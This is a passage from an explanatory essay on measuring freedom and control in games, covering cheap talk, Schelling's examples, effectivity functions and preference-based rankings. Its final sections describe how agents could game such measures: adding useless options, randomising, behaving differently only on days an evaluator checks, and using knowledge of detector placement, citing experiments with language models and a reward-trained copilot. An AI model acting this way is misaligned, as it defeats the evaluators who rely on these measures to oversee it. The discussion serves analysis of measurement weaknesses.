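| 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 bits |

These limits hold even if the head can send any message of any length. They are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the director ignores the head and the head has no reason to say anything informative.

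The head would be better off without the ability to lie. With a bias of 0.1, the head's average loss is 0.041 under the two-message arrangement but 0.010 if the director always learns the truth. The director's average loss falls from 0.031 to 0. As in the entry game, a player is worse off for having an option that the other side knows about, and here removing it helps both sides. Schelling makes a similar point about penalties for fraud, which make a person's tax return better evidence of what they can afford.

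*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that giving the receiver an imperfect signal of their own can make the sender's messages less informative. The receiver isn't necessarily worse off, because the signal may supply more information than the messages lose. But we can't work out what the receiver will know by adding the signal's information to what the messages conveyed before.

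### Closing a channel for protection

A threat can't work unless it reaches its target. Schelling observes that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he can't find, and that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Someone may therefore prevent a threat by destroying a communication channel, even if the other side can see why they did it. But they have to destroy it before the other side commits itself. If the target leaves town once the threat is binding, they won't be there to give in and prevent the harm.

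Schelling also lists the mandatory secret ballot among the devices that protect people from threats. A voter who could prove how they voted could sell the vote or be punished for it. With two candidates, secrecy closes a channel of up to 1 bit from the voter to anyone who wants to check. It protects voters only because it is mandatory. If they could choose to show their ballots, a briber or a bully could demand to see them, and refusing would look suspicious.

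Losing this channel would lower the voter's calculated empowerment, because the voter can no longer affect what the briber sees. The calculation would need to include a prediction of the briber's threats to show that the voter gains the ability to choose a candidate without fear.

### Listing what a player can guarantee

The measures so far need an assumption about what the other players do. An effectivity function avoids this by listing, for each player or group, the sets of outcomes they can keep the result within, whatever everyone else does.

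Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, gives the example of two people who each choose a white or a blue shirt. If they choose at the same time, each can guarantee only the colour of their own shirt. If the second person sees the first person's shirt before choosing, the second person can also guarantee that the shirts match, or that they differ. The first person can still guarantee only the colour of their own shirt.

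We can apply this test to the entry game, before and after the incumbent loses the option to accommodate.

| | Accommodation possible | Accommodation impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent can guarantee | "No entry or sharing", "no entry or a price war" | "No entry or a price war" |
| The entrant can guarantee | "No entry", "sharing or a price war" | "No entry", "a price war" |
| Incumbent's payoff | 2 | 4 |
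| Entrant's payoff | 2 | 0 |

The incumbent can guarantee less than before, and the entrant can now decide the outcome completely, yet the incumbent's payoff rises and the entrant's falls. The effectivity functions correctly list what each player can guarantee, but the entrant can only choose between getting nothing and losing money. Because effectivity functions leave out what the players want, they don't show that the entrant has become worse off.

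### Ranking the rules of a game

Another group of measures ranks game forms. A game form specifies what each player can do and which outcome follows from each combination of choices, but not what the players prefer.

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that other people's options affect our own freedom. Suppose someone enjoys walking in a forest, and a new law allows the neighbours to hunt there. The walker can still go into the forest, so a count of the walker's own options would not change, but the walker may now get shot.

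The paper proposes two rankings, both based on the preferences of the person whose freedom we are judging. The Max ranking compares game forms by the best outcome that could happen, and the MaxMin ranking by the best outcome the person can guarantee. For example, a non-smoker might be happy for others to smoke a little but hate a room full of smoke. Max ranks a restaurant with a smoking area higher, because the others might smoke moderately, while MaxMin ranks one that bans smoking higher.

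The two rankings follow from axioms that differ mainly in how they treat other people's options. Under Max, a new option for someone else never reduces your freedom, while under MaxMin it never increases it. The hunters are a counterexample to the first assumption. A law that lets doctors practise modern medicine as well as traditional methods counts against the second, since it gives their patients a chance of better treatment. Bervoets recognises that both assumptions are too extreme and that each ranking depends on only one outcome. Under both rankings, an extra option of your own never reduces your freedom.

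Neither ranking detects what happened in the two earlier games:

| | Incumbent loses the option to accommodate | Driver gains a third route |
|---|---|---|
| Number of own options | 2 → 1 | 2 → 3 |
| Best possible result (Max) | 4 → 4 | 61 → 61 minutes |
| Best guaranteed result (MaxMin) | 2 → 0 | 116 → 116 minutes |
| Equilibrium result | 2 → 4 | 83 → 92 minutes |

A driver's shortest possible travel time comes from having the northern or southern route alone. The shortest time a driver can guarantee, whatever the others do, is the time it takes when all six cars use the same one of these routes. The new road changes neither time.

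Bervoets deliberately leaves out other people's preferences, because we rarely know them in full and it would be odd if your freedom changed merely because your neighbours' tastes did. He calls freedom measured this way ex ante freedom, as opposed to ex post freedom, which depends on what would happen once we know everyone's preferences. Such rankings are therefore useful for judging a set of rules that will outlast the people now living under it. They are less useful for predicting who gains from a change in the rules, because in both games the result depended on what the other players wanted.

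*Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes* (Bervoets 2007) ranks game forms without using anyone's preferences. For each game form, it finds the player's strategy that leaves the fewest possible outcomes for the other player to decide, and ranks the game form by that number, with fewer outcomes ranking higher. For the incumbent, the number is two both before and after the option disappears. A player with only one action and a certain result gets the best possible score. Bervoets explains that the ranking measures predictability, not freedom of choice, so it can't replace a count of options.

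### Using observed behaviour instead

*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) uses how people actually behave as well as the rules. The paper derives a two-part score from axioms, consisting of the value a policymaker puts on the outcomes and a measure of freedom. This measure is the mutual information between a player's strategies and the outcomes for that player, a form of effective empowerment.

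For example, in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s, no bus passenger was legally required to give up a seat to another. In practice, drivers often told black passengers to stand so that white passengers could sit, and those who refused faced arrest. Counting legal options would therefore overstate black passengers' freedom, and counting everything physically possible would include absurd options such as building their own vehicle. Mutual information excludes options that nobody uses, and it falls when the outcome depends on something other than the passenger's choice.

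However, the freedom measure is neutral about which outcomes people bring about. Rommeswinkel points out that when only a small share of black passengers refuse and go to prison, an increase in that share raises measured freedom, because more passengers are choosing a distinct outcome. The policymaker's valuation has to make up for this, so the freedom measure shouldn't be used alone.

The measure also doesn't help with the entry game. Both firms' behaviour is certain before and after the change, so the measure assigns each firm zero both times.

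### Adding options to raise the score

People and machines may behave differently once they know that someone is measuring options. If a rule required a landlord to leave every tenant at least 3 bits of choice, he could comply by offering the same flat in eight paint colours, which would be as little use to most tenants as the board of seven switches. Rommeswinkel's measure leaves out options that nobody uses, so it would give zero if every tenant chose white, but it would still give 3 bits if tenants chose all eight colours equally often.

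Useless variety can raise an agent's score. In Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner's tests, invalid commands raised the scores of the smallest language models. Those models weren't trying to raise their scores, so the result shows a weakness in the measure but doesn't show that any agent has deliberately exploited it.

Training on a measure can have a similar effect without any such intention. Du and colleagues' copilot kept the spacecraft hovering when the bonus for keeping options open was too large. It had learned to do what earned reward, which doesn't require knowing that anyone was measuring options.

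### Randomising to deny others control

An agent can also lower someone else's score by becoming unpredictable, as Ben did when he tossed a coin to set his switch. Unpredictability lowers Rommeswinkel's measure in the same way.

Ben could even know in advance what he will do, for example by tossing the coin a thousand times and writing down the results. Without the list, Ann would have no control over the light, but a friend with a copy would have a full bit in her place. An evaluator would also conclude that the switch gives 1 bit of control if they had the list, and none if they didn't.

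The argument that randomising works is mathematical, so it isn't evidence of how often agents would do it. Randomising would also be hard to detect, because agents can have innocent reasons to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, tossing a fair coin is the only way to avoid giving the other player an advantage.

### Adapting to the evaluator's assumptions

Suppose an evaluator measures Ann's control only on Mondays, and Ben finds out. He can leave his switch alone on Mondays and set it by coin toss on the other six days. The evaluator reports 1 bit, although Ann has no control for most of the week. Checking on random days would prevent this only if Ben couldn't tell when a check was taking place.

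An agent can exploit a mistaken model even if the evaluator checks every day. For example, an assistant could exploit the gap in Yang and colleagues' estimate by standing ready to block the bystander and moving only when necessary. Heitzig and Potham warn about "wishful thinking" in a case where the robot influences the model itself. Both points are arguments about what could happen.

Experiments suggest that knowing how someone uses a measure can help an attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests of MESA, attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker knew where the detectors were as well as how the measure ranked the channels. The researchers designed these attacks, so the tests show how much the information helped but not whether an agent would seek it out and use it.

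A measure can also harm an agent when no one deceives the evaluator. Suppose the incumbent's owners forbid it to give up any of its options, and the entrant knows this. The incumbent then can't sign the contract with its customers, so the entrant enters, and the incumbent gets 2 instead of 4. This prediction follows from the payoffs and assumes the entrant believes the owners will enforce their rule.
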